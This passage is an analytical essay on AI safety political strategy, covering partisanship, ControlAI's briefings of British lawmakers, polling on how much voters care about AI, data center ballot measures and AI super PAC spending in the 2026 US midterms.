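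Vice President JD Vance will be harder to win over. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes him as an opponent of heavy regulation who also distrusts concentrated corporate power. When AI executives called for government oversight in September 2026, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse," because rules could shut out smaller competitors. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) dismisses his skepticism about AI as an act. Herd is more hopeful, since Vance has publicly changed his mind on other important questions. If Vance's suspicion is sincere, support from AI companies could make a safety bill less attractive to him, and a pastor or a general would be a better advocate than a chief executive.

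Herd wants campaigners to concentrate on conservatives, to stop AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause. That fits badly with Schlozman's theory, because a movement can't give up its independence to two rival parties at once. Campaigners who follow Herd would be choosing the drug companies' method over the unions'. They might still divide the work between separate groups of AI safety supporters, one in each party, but each group would have to help elect the other's opponents.

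### Who captures whom

The main objection to joining a party is that the party may stop listening. In *Uneasy Alliances*, Frymer calls a group captured if it votes overwhelmingly for one party and the other party doesn't want its votes. The group can't credibly threaten to leave, so its own party's leaders neglect it and court swing voters. Frymer doesn't count a group as captured if it stays because the party serves it well.

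His leading example is Black Americans. In 1992 Bill Clinton set out to win back white voters, and for the first time in almost three decades the Democratic platform didn't mention redressing racial injustice. Clinton also publicly attacked the rapper Sister Souljah. White voters approved of his remarks by three to one and Black voters disapproved by almost as much, but the Republicans weren't competing for Black votes.

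One reply is that a group can threaten a politician in a primary even if it would never vote for the other party. Changing the result of a primary can also take far fewer voters than changing the result of a general election. Suppose 50,000 people vote in a House primary and the winner beats a single opponent by 52% to 48%. The result would have been different if 1,001 of the winner's supporters had switched. If the same district then votes 60% to 40% in a general election with 350,000 voters, 35,001 of the winner's supporters would have had to switch.

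Abortion opponents used this kind of leverage. Once the Democrats supported abortion rights, abortion opponents had no other major party to turn to, and Frymer treats the Christian Right as another captured group. Yet they kept winning Republican primaries, and ambitious Republicans dropped long-held positions to satisfy them. In 2022 a Supreme Court with a majority of Republican appointees overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had protected abortion rights nationally. Frymer's theory predicted the wrong result, at least on abortion.

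But voting in primaries isn't enough. Most Black Democrats who voted in the 1992 primaries chose Clinton, and he still kept his distance from them in the general election. The abortion opponents had their own candidates and were prepared to defeat Republicans who wouldn't commit themselves.

A movement has captured a party when politicians who break with it tend to lose their nominations. If they can break with it and keep its support, the party has captured the movement. Neither has happened with AI safety campaigners, since both parties might still want them. That could change if Republicans turned firmly against AI regulation. If a Democratic senator then voted against mandatory testing, and AI safety donors still funded her next campaign because her opponent was worse, her party would have captured them.

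## The case for staying nonpartisan

Some campaigners want to keep AI safety out of party competition, partly because a party can't capture a group that never joins it. Another reason is Herd's fear that if one party takes up the cause, the other will turn against it.

### Three strategies with one name

People who call themselves nonpartisan can mean different things. Some stay out of elections and try to persuade whoever holds a seat, as the nonprofit ControlAI does with British lawmakers.

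Others would spend money on elections but divide it evenly between the parties. The cryptocurrency industry did something like this in 2024, when its super PAC Fairshake and two affiliates supported both Democrats and Republicans. They also spent about $40 million against one Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and lost his seat. So a group that supports both parties can still hurt one of them badly in a close race.

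Splitting money evenly between the parties also gets harder to justify once they diverge. Suppose 40 Democrats and 10 Republicans sponsor a bill to test AI models. A group that gives every sponsor the same amount will spend 80% of its money on Democrats. To split its money evenly, it would have to give each Republican sponsor four times as much as each Democratic one, or fund Republicans who don't support the bill.

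The AI policy writer Anton Leicht proposes a third approach, with many separate groups that can each talk to a different political camp. A Republican presidential candidate from outside the party's mainstream might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist would refuse anyone with ties to AI companies. Some of the groups could be openly partisan, since only the movement as a whole has to reach both sides. Leicht's practical reason for reaching both is that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters in both parties must be able to defend it to their own voters.

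### Why concentrated money provokes counterspending

Leicht expected many employees of AI companies to become rich when their companies went public and to spend some of the money on politics. Only a few advocacy groups were ready to take it, which he thinks would have made the money much less effective.

If a few similar groups do nearly all the spending, opponents can describe them as a single faction and raise money against it. Opponents then have reason to attack each candidate the groups endorse, because defeating her would deny the movement an ally in Congress and show other politicians that its money can't protect them. Both sides therefore end up spending in the same districts.

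Leicht also thinks attackers can get by with a fraction of the money, because they only have to draw enough hostile attention to the spending. The more one side spends, the stronger the reaction. Politicians who watch such a fight may decide to say nothing about AI, and Leicht reports that congressional leaders were already encouraging this.

Leicht's main example is a Democratic primary in Manhattan, in which rival AI super PACs fought over Alex Bores and Bores lost. This is weak evidence, and Leicht admits that nobody has a very compelling account of what happened.

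The argument also assumes that opponents react to who funds a candidate. An industry super PAC could instead attack any candidate who sponsors a licensing bill, and then it wouldn't matter whether her support came from one group or ten. Dividing the money among several groups would probably help most with politicians whom nobody associates with the AI safety movement, such as defense hawks.

Some campaigners think that Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority against labor unions, child safety groups and public opinion. They therefore want the movement to put all its resources behind that coalition. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks it overrates what extra money can do. He argues that money helps most in finding an argument for AI safety that suits a politician and gives her a reason to stick to it. Beyond that point, more money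 mostly goes into expensive election fights.

Leicht's plan also has drawbacks. The groups would contradict one another in public, and donors would have to hire experienced political operatives whose tactics they couldn't control. He prefers this to "a strong consensus on weakly-held beliefs." He thinks safety groups discouraged other politicians from trying compromises when they attacked the Trahan-Obernolte draft, which combined federal safety rules with preemption.

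### Specialists and public fights

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described two settings in which governments make policy. Most of the time, a small circle of agencies, legislative committees and interest groups handles a subject, treating it as a technical matter and changing policy in small steps. Occasionally a disaster, a social movement or a new moral argument pushes the subject out of that circle, and party leaders start to fight over it in public. Large, sudden policy changes can follow. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

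A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has applied the distinction to AI, using gun control as a warning. The writer says US policymakers and experts mostly treated gun control as a question of crime and public safety until the late 1970s. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members shifted the organization's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Gun policy became a matter of party identity, and some states let people carry guns without a permit while others expanded background checks and let courts take guns from people who seemed dangerous.

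Even so, large majorities in both parties still want to keep guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. The writer expects that a party hostile to AI safety would likewise accept some measures. The damage from polarization would then depend on how many measures it takes to prevent a catastrophe. If incident reporting is enough, both parties might still agree to it, but they would be much less likely to agree on a licensing system.

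The gun example oversimplifies the history. Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, after the assassinations of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert Kennedy, so public anger had shaped gun laws before the Cincinnati convention.

Most of the writer's remedies would give politicians in both parties the same facts. AI companies would report incidents to a confidential database, as pilots do, and experts would brief both parties every year. The writer also suggests that campaigners keep some distance from the AI ethics community without attacking it. That community works on problems such as biased models, and many people see it as left-wing.

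But leaving a subject to specialists helps only if they want what you want. In Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case, American nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee promoted and supervised the industry for about two decades. Critics made progress after they took their complaints to courts, state regulators and other committees.

AI companies have a similar advantage in Britain. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry representatives outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. If ministers make policy quietly in meetings like these, the companies will have most of the influence.

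### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, is the usual model of agreement across party lines. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. In 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica.

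Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Later agreements turned the cut into a full phaseout, and every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

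President Reagan disliked regulation, and his administration was divided over the treaty. His interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative, and critics ridiculed him for it. But White House economists estimated that preventing skin cancer deaths would be worth far more than the controls would cost. A lawsuit had also raised the prospect of new CFC rules at home, and American manufacturers wanted any limits to bind their foreign competitors too. Reagan, who had undergone surgery for skin cancer, sided with the treaty's supporters. The Senate approved it by 83 to 0.

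Margaret Thatcher took longer to persuade. During the negotiations her government resisted deep cuts in CFCs, as did the British chemical company ICI. By 1988 the evidence against CFCs was stronger, and Thatcher, a chemist by training, began to speak publicly about the atmosphere. In 1989 she hosted an international conference in London to build support for faster action.

AI shares only some of the conditions that made this possible. Scientists could measure the Antarctic losses when governments signed, even though they hadn't fully explained them. AI campaigners can point to real incidents, such as the breaches of government systems in Australia and the US that Davies (2026) mentions in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. These incidents are good evidence that companies don't fully control the agents they have now, but they don't show how likely a far more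 capable system is to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that.

CFCs also had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. ControlAI offers lawmakers a substitute of sorts, arguing that specialized AI for science and medicine can bring benefits without superintelligence. But people who bought refrigerators didn't much care which gas was inside, whereas many AI customers are paying for a general-purpose system. The lack of a substitute matters less for testing and incident reporting, which don't require anyone to give up a product.

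Industry cooperation will also be harder to get than it was for CFCs. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell the replacements. Even so, it told senators in March 1988 that the science didn't justify drastic cuts, then announced a phaseout weeks later, after a new scientific report. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have little business besides AI. Some AI executives have asked for government oversight, and like the CFC makers, they would probably accept rules more readily if the rules also bound their competitors. But governments would have to include China, and in 1987 neither superpower thought that CFCs would decide their rivalry.

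Consumers, as well as diplomats and scientists, helped bring about the treaty. Americans had turned against aerosol sprays in the 1970s, and the US government had banned CFCs in most of them by the end of 1978.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff contacted lawmakers, met them and asked them to sign a statement. The statement cites warnings from scientists and AI executives about extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

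García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that several MPs and staffers warned early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction." The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the campaign spread more easily.

García Martínez also gives every party the same message and found that a lawmaker's background affected a meeting more than party did. García Martínez warns that someone who changes the message to please one side will lose the trust of both. This seems to conflict with Leicht's wish for groups that speak to each camp in its own language. The two approaches are compatible if the groups give different honest reasons for the same law, but Leicht's potential donors want different laws. Some would keep the most advanced models inside the companies,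 and others would nationalize them.

By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, according to lgonza, who belongs to a community that some ControlAI staff helped found. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories included about 7% of MPs. Roughly half of the lawmakers who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives the total as over 125.

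lgonza doesn't break the total down by party, but the signatories include Anneliese Dodds of Labour, the Conservative former AI minister Viscount Camrose and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones.

The campaign has changed what Parliament discusses more than it has changed the law. In March 2026, Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ControlAI bill to ban superintelligence, with possible prison sentences for offenders. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

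More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government refused. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because its copyright law made it illegal to train the necessary models there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. Narayan also said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks.

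Burnham moved closer to the campaigners at the end of November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact." Under the compact, humans would keep control of AI systems and independent experts would check developers' work, but so far neither plan binds any company.

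It's hard to say how much ControlAI contributed to this. Its briefings may have made ministers more willing to act, but Burnham had also just heard from AI company leaders and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A cyberattack had also hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled it.

### Opponents can polarize an issue anyway

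Nonpartisan campaigners can't stop other people from making AI partisan. A LessWrong writer who wants AI safety to remain bipartisan accepts this, noting that climate campaigners appealed to everyone's children and the fossil fuel industry still spent decades presenting their cause as a left-wing hobby. In his history of US environmentalism, Jeffrey Heninger puts more weight on choices that could have gone differently. The LessWrong writer thinks bipartisanship takes constant work, including finding champions in both parties and giving each party its own reasons to care.

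The writer wants campaigners to fight for political measures such as export controls, liability for harm caused by AI companies, and treaties, but to stop giving public opinions on housing, immigration and the Middle East. If an astronomer found an asteroid that might hit Earth and kept posting about zoning reform, people would begin to doubt that the asteroid was real. The advice is easy to follow and probably sound, but it removes only one of opponents' lines of attack.

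One critic replied that the left already wants to restrain AI companies, and that the movement had wasted a natural alliance by courting Republicans. Another commenter answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes the left a poor partner for people who think AI could soon become uncontrollable.

Technical work with officials can also become partisan because of who the officials are. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. One advocate concluded that the movement should endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. That would reduce the danger, but it would also give each party a veto over which bills the movement could endorse.

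### Politicians can agree and do nothing

Voters may not punish a politician who ignores a nonpartisan campaign. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won the election, but more than two years later its AI minister was still arguing that he didn't need a bill. An MP can sign ControlAI's statement, stay loyal to a government that rejects Sobel's ban, and lose few or no votes.

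An earlier British campaign put more pressure on politicians without dividing the parties. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. Eighteen months after the launch, the government put a climate bill in its program, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008 with near-unanimous support. The Conservative leader David Cameron was trying to make his party look greener, so neither main party wanted to be the one that blocked the bill.

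The Big Ask campaign made climate change a valence issue on which both parties wanted voters' approval. AI safety campaigners could try to do the same, but they would need many more voters to press their representatives. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced five to ten signatures.

The consensus on climate didn't last. From 2021 a group of Conservative MPs organized against Britain's net-zero policies, and in October 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. By then the Act had been in force for almost 17 years. An AI law that lasted that long would cover the whole period that many campaigners consider most dangerous.

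## What voters say and how they vote on AI

Every strategy for passing AI laws rests on an assumption about how many votes AI can change. In polls from the fall of 2026, the share of voters who cared about AI ranged from 1% to more than half, mostly because pollsters asked about it in different ways.

Buchanan's 1% is the lowest figure and comes from his own firm, Cygnal. Mills reports it without a sample size or the exact wording. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. EconoTimes reports much higher figures from AP-NORC and Gallup, which let people rate several issues as important. The highest figure comes from exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters,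 though not the most important issue.

| Poll | Who answered | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after November 3 | Voters | What drove their vote | AI, 1% |
| NBC News, October | Voters | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centers, 3% |
| Gallup, October | Registered voters | Issues "extremely important" to their vote for Congress | Data center construction, 30% |
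| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | Issues among the most important to their vote | AI, 35% |
| Exit polls, November 3 | Midterm voters | Whether it was a major factor in their vote | AI data centers, over 50% |

Cygnal and NBC asked people for their main concern, while the other pollsters let people say that many issues mattered. In AP-NORC's poll, 85% put the economy among their most important issues, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. AI trailed each of the others by far more than the poll's 3.9-point margin of error.

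Naming an issue in a poll also brings it to respondents' minds. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked people to list up to five problems for the government to work on, without suggesting any, and AI didn't make the top ten. Concern may have grown over the next ten months, but some of the 35% probably wouldn't have mentioned AI without being prompted.

But questions that allow only one answer make almost every issue look small. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, the most common specific economic answer was the cost of living, at 15%. Three percent for data centers is a respectable start for an issue that hardly anyone would have named in 2024.

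AI is still a long way from deciding elections. In August, Garekar wrote in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (2026) that AI was approaching the resonance abortion had in the 2022 midterms. In the 2022 exit polls, 27% of voters chose abortion as their most important issue from a list of five. A short list inflates that figure, but hardly enough to explain the gap between it and AI's 1% or 3%.

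### Why support for regulation says little about salience

Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) shows how much support for a policy can differ from the issue's salience. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Voters favored more regulation to protect against AI's risks and threats by 48 points (about 74% to 26%), compared with 36 points for expanding access to health care and ending price gouging on prescription drugs.

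Those margins are larger for AI than for health care, but they don't measure importance. In AP-NORC's poll, about twice as many people named health care as named AI among their most important issues.

In a choice between two statements, someone who has worried about AI for years counts the same as someone who first thought about it when asked. Navigator's results add up to 100%, so they don't show how many people had no real opinion. "Risks and threats" could also mean anything from fake videos to human extinction.

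Some pollsters mention a downside of regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll of 1,202 adults in late September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development. That is stronger evidence of support than a question that mentions no downside, but many people would be happy to see AI development slow. A voter who chooses a candidate who'd regulate AI over one who'd lower her insurance premiums has to give up something she wants.

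A voter may also see no candidate who agrees with her on AI. In another July survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### What 1% of voters could change

Suppose 1% of voters decide on AI alone and split 80 to 20 in favor of the candidate who'd regulate it more. They give her 0.8 points and her opponent 0.2, so they add 0.6 points to her margin. How much of that is due to AI depends on how the same people would have voted without the issue:

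change in margin = share who decide on AI × (her lead among them − the lead she'd have had among them anyway)

If these voters would otherwise have split evenly, the change in the margin is 1% × (60 − 0) = 0.6 points. If they would have favored her 80 to 20 anyway, perhaps because most of them already supported her party, the change is zero. If they would have favored her opponent 80 to 20, it is 1% × (60 + 60) = 1.2 points. So AI could have moved the margin by more than 0.6 points only if these voters would otherwise have leaned toward her opponent.

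Few races are that close. In 2024, three of the 435 House races and two Senate races, in Pennsylvania and Michigan, finished within 0.6 points. A full count for 2026 requires final margins from every state, including California, which often has some of the closest House races and doesn't certify its results until December. Democrats won many contests by wide margins, so there is no obvious reason to expect many more close races than in 2024. Even in a race that close, AI could have decided the result only if it helped the candidate who won.

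The estimate also depends on the 1% and the 80 to 20 split. The split is made up and would be hard to measure, because 1% of a 1,000-person poll is only ten people. The 1% is a national figure, and the share could be several times higher in a district where a company wants to build a data center. If AI reached the 7% that Herd hoped for, the same split would be worth 4.2 points, enough to decide many more races.

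The calculation also leaves out voters for whom AI was a lesser reason. Suppose 10% of voters gave AI some weight, and it changed the choice of one in ten of them, or 1% of all voters. If they all switched from the same candidate to the same rival, the margin would move by 2 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. No poll in the table shows how many such voters there were.

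Politicians may respond before anyone can measure such an effect. In spring 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional aides surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI and data centers to be among voters' top three issues. By the end of August, as Garekar reported, New York's governor had ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centers, and both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania were promising to restrict them.

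### Which worries voters have in mind

Three of the five polls in the table had questions about data centers, and none had questions about AI risk. People who object to data centers complain about electricity bills, water use, noise, and buildings that appear in the neighborhood with little notice. These complaints have little to do with what AI might do.

Electricity bills may give the issue more influence than polls suggest. Reason argues that the 3% in NBC's poll understates that influence, because voters' main worry about data centers is the price of power, and the cost of living was the most common top concern in the same poll. Some people who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of data centers.

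But if that's how the issue moves votes, politicians can respond to voters without regulating AI. The Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown promised in an ad to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. A law like that could satisfy voters who are angry about their bills, but it would still let companies train any model they liked.

People also worry about AI's effects on the environment, careers and children. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, that they feared for the careers they were just starting. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that 69% of parents worried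 about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

Questions about superintelligence come closer to AI risk. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters in late September 2026 and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

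A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64% of US adults thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The two results are similar, but they came from different questions. The institute's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology once it was proven safe.

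A majority of Americans seem to dislike the idea of superintelligence when a pollster describes it to them. Neither result shows that it would affect their vote, despite the headline on Mousicos's article.

Campaigners have also cited the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36% in two years, but they don't give the wording of the question behind either figure. The 67% must come from an earlier poll, because one survey can't show a fall. If the earlier poll asked "Are you concerned about losing control of AI?" and the later one asked people to pick their main worries from a list, the number could halve without anyone changing their mind. If the fall is real, the public became less concerned about AI risk while the campaign to publicize it was growing.

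Another figure attributed to the foundation, that 70% of people wanted humans kept in control of decisions, gives more reason for doubt. People can want that control without worrying that they'll lose it, but the gap between 70% and 36% shows how much the answer depends on the question.

Pew has asked the same question for several years, so its polling is a better guide to the trend, though the question measures general unease about AI. In June 2026, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in 2023, despite the new anger at data centers.

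### A British experiment on what makes people act

In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran an experiment to test which of these worries make people more willing to act. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

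On the group's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative to one another, so a 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, so at least some were willing to act.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to win elections by warning about extinction. ControlAI used that warning to win over British lawmakers, but it could brief them one at a time. A voter who hears the same warning in an ad may feel powerless, while she can sign a petition against a data center and see the developer leave. However, the experiment didn't measure votes, and signing a petition is much easier than abandoning a party.

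Campaigners can talk about existential risk without drawing concern away from AI's immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the immediate harms.

### The data center ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that affected data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted them by what they would do:

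| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Nonbinding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or other steps to allow particular projects | 6 | Rejected |
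| Review requirement for certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

The side that wanted limits lost only the Harwood vote. Voters had also favored limits in all six local measures earlier in the year.

These votes are better evidence of opposition than any poll because most of them had consequences. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

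But 40 out of 41 probably overstates how hostile the country is to data centers. Ohio held 21 of the contests, and four of those were about rezoning land in a single city, Wilmington. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people. A town that wants a data center for the tax revenue has little reason to hold a vote on banning one, and Mamo noted that some parts of the country want that kind of development.

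Some of the campaigns were one-sided too. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban in June after residents complained about noise, air pollution and electricity rates. According to Governing, the measure had no formal opposition. The developer had withdrawn in March and said it wouldn't take part in the campaign.

The votes on these measures are even weaker evidence of what people think about AI risk, because none of the measures concerned what AI systems may do or how companies should test them. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. That would cover a large enough factory as well as a data center. Both daily chatbot users and people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe could have voted for it.

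Fear of AI may have contributed. Persily thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Researchers could test how much this matters by comparing votes on data centers with votes on warehouses or factories that use similar amounts of land, power and water. If data centers did much worse, the likely reason would be something about AI or the companies behind it.

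A local ban can also fail to slow AI development, since the company can build in the next county. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power might slow work on the most advanced systems. But the shortage would also slow medical research and routine office software, and the bans wouldn't require anyone to test a dangerous model before releasing it.

### Do candidates gain votes by opposing AI?

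Voters who oppose data centers don't necessarily choose candidates who agree with them. In the exit polls, most people who opposed having one in their community voted for Democrats, and CBS News concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But most Republicans also opposed data centers, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

The pattern could appear even if the issue changed nobody's vote. Suppose 53 of 100 voters choose the Democrat and 47 the Republican, for reasons unrelated to AI. If 45 of the Democrat's voters and 35 of the Republican's oppose a local data center, then 56% of the center's opponents voted Democratic.

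Newsweek scored every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. Congressional Republicans as a group leaned toward the booster side on data centers, so in a bad year for the party many of the losers would have been boosters anyway. The figure would be stronger evidence that supporting AI hurt candidates if boosters were much rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats.

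However, Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis cited by Reason. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out by opposing them. Campaigns also choose what to advertise, and Democrats may have talked about data centers mostly in conservative districts, where a more partisan message would have failed and they were likely to do worse whatever they said.

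An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask people to choose between pairs of invented candidates, randomly varying each candidate's party, economic plans and position on AI. Because of the randomization, a candidate's AI policy wouldn't be tied to her party or district. If candidates who supported licensing advanced AI won 52% of the pairings and candidates who opposed it won 48%, the difference would measure how much the position helped. Researchers could also test whether a promise to prevent loss of control over AI wins as many votes as a promise to lower electricity bills.

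Political scientists often run experiments like this on other subjects, but there don't seem to be any published ones on AI risk. The nearest substitute is Quinnipiac's question about whether people prefer candidates who favor stricter AI guardrails. It gives people no other reason to choose between the candidates, so it can't show whether Republicans or Democrats would vote for the other party's candidate to get those guardrails.

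Even a good experiment would probably overstate how much candidates' positions on AI affect votes in a real election, because all the participants would read those positions, while many actual voters never learn them.

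## What happened to candidates and AI money in the 2026 US midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, as Sataua reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). That was a record for AI groups, but only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) gave for all outside spending on congressional races.

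Some reports used a much larger figure, $250 million, which combines AI and cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributed about $170 million of midterm spending to crypto, including $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown won in Ohio anyway, but that spending had little to do with AI.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the larger AI network, launched in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override stricter state laws. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. In October it added a third, Building the Future, for candidates who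 favor data centers. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network as an explicit copy of the crypto industry's Fairshake, with which it shares a strategist.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it and push for stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Much of its money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors.

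Anthropic has disclosed giving the nonprofit $20 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Such a restriction has limited force, since a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's lead super PAC, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026).

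Leading the Future spent $37.6 million across 50 races, by Citation Needed's count. Half of that supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed a Democrat. By December 1, Public First's Democratic and Republican arms had spent about $26.4 million, with $18.5 million from the Democratic arm (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and $7.9 million from the Republican arm (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). Trackers differ by a few million dollars. Citation Needed, for example, lists only $16 million for the Democratic arm.

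Both networks claim to have raised more than their super PACs have reported. Leading the Future's super PACs have reported $80.8 million, but in April the group and its affiliates announced a total of over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action told reporters in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Each network includes a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, so outsiders can't check either claim.

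Smaller groups spent most of the remaining $15 million or so. One of them, You Can Push Back, gets its money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but campaigns mainly for AI regulation. A tally that sorted spending by the industry in which donors made their fortunes would misclassify it.

### Bores and Lasher in Manhattan

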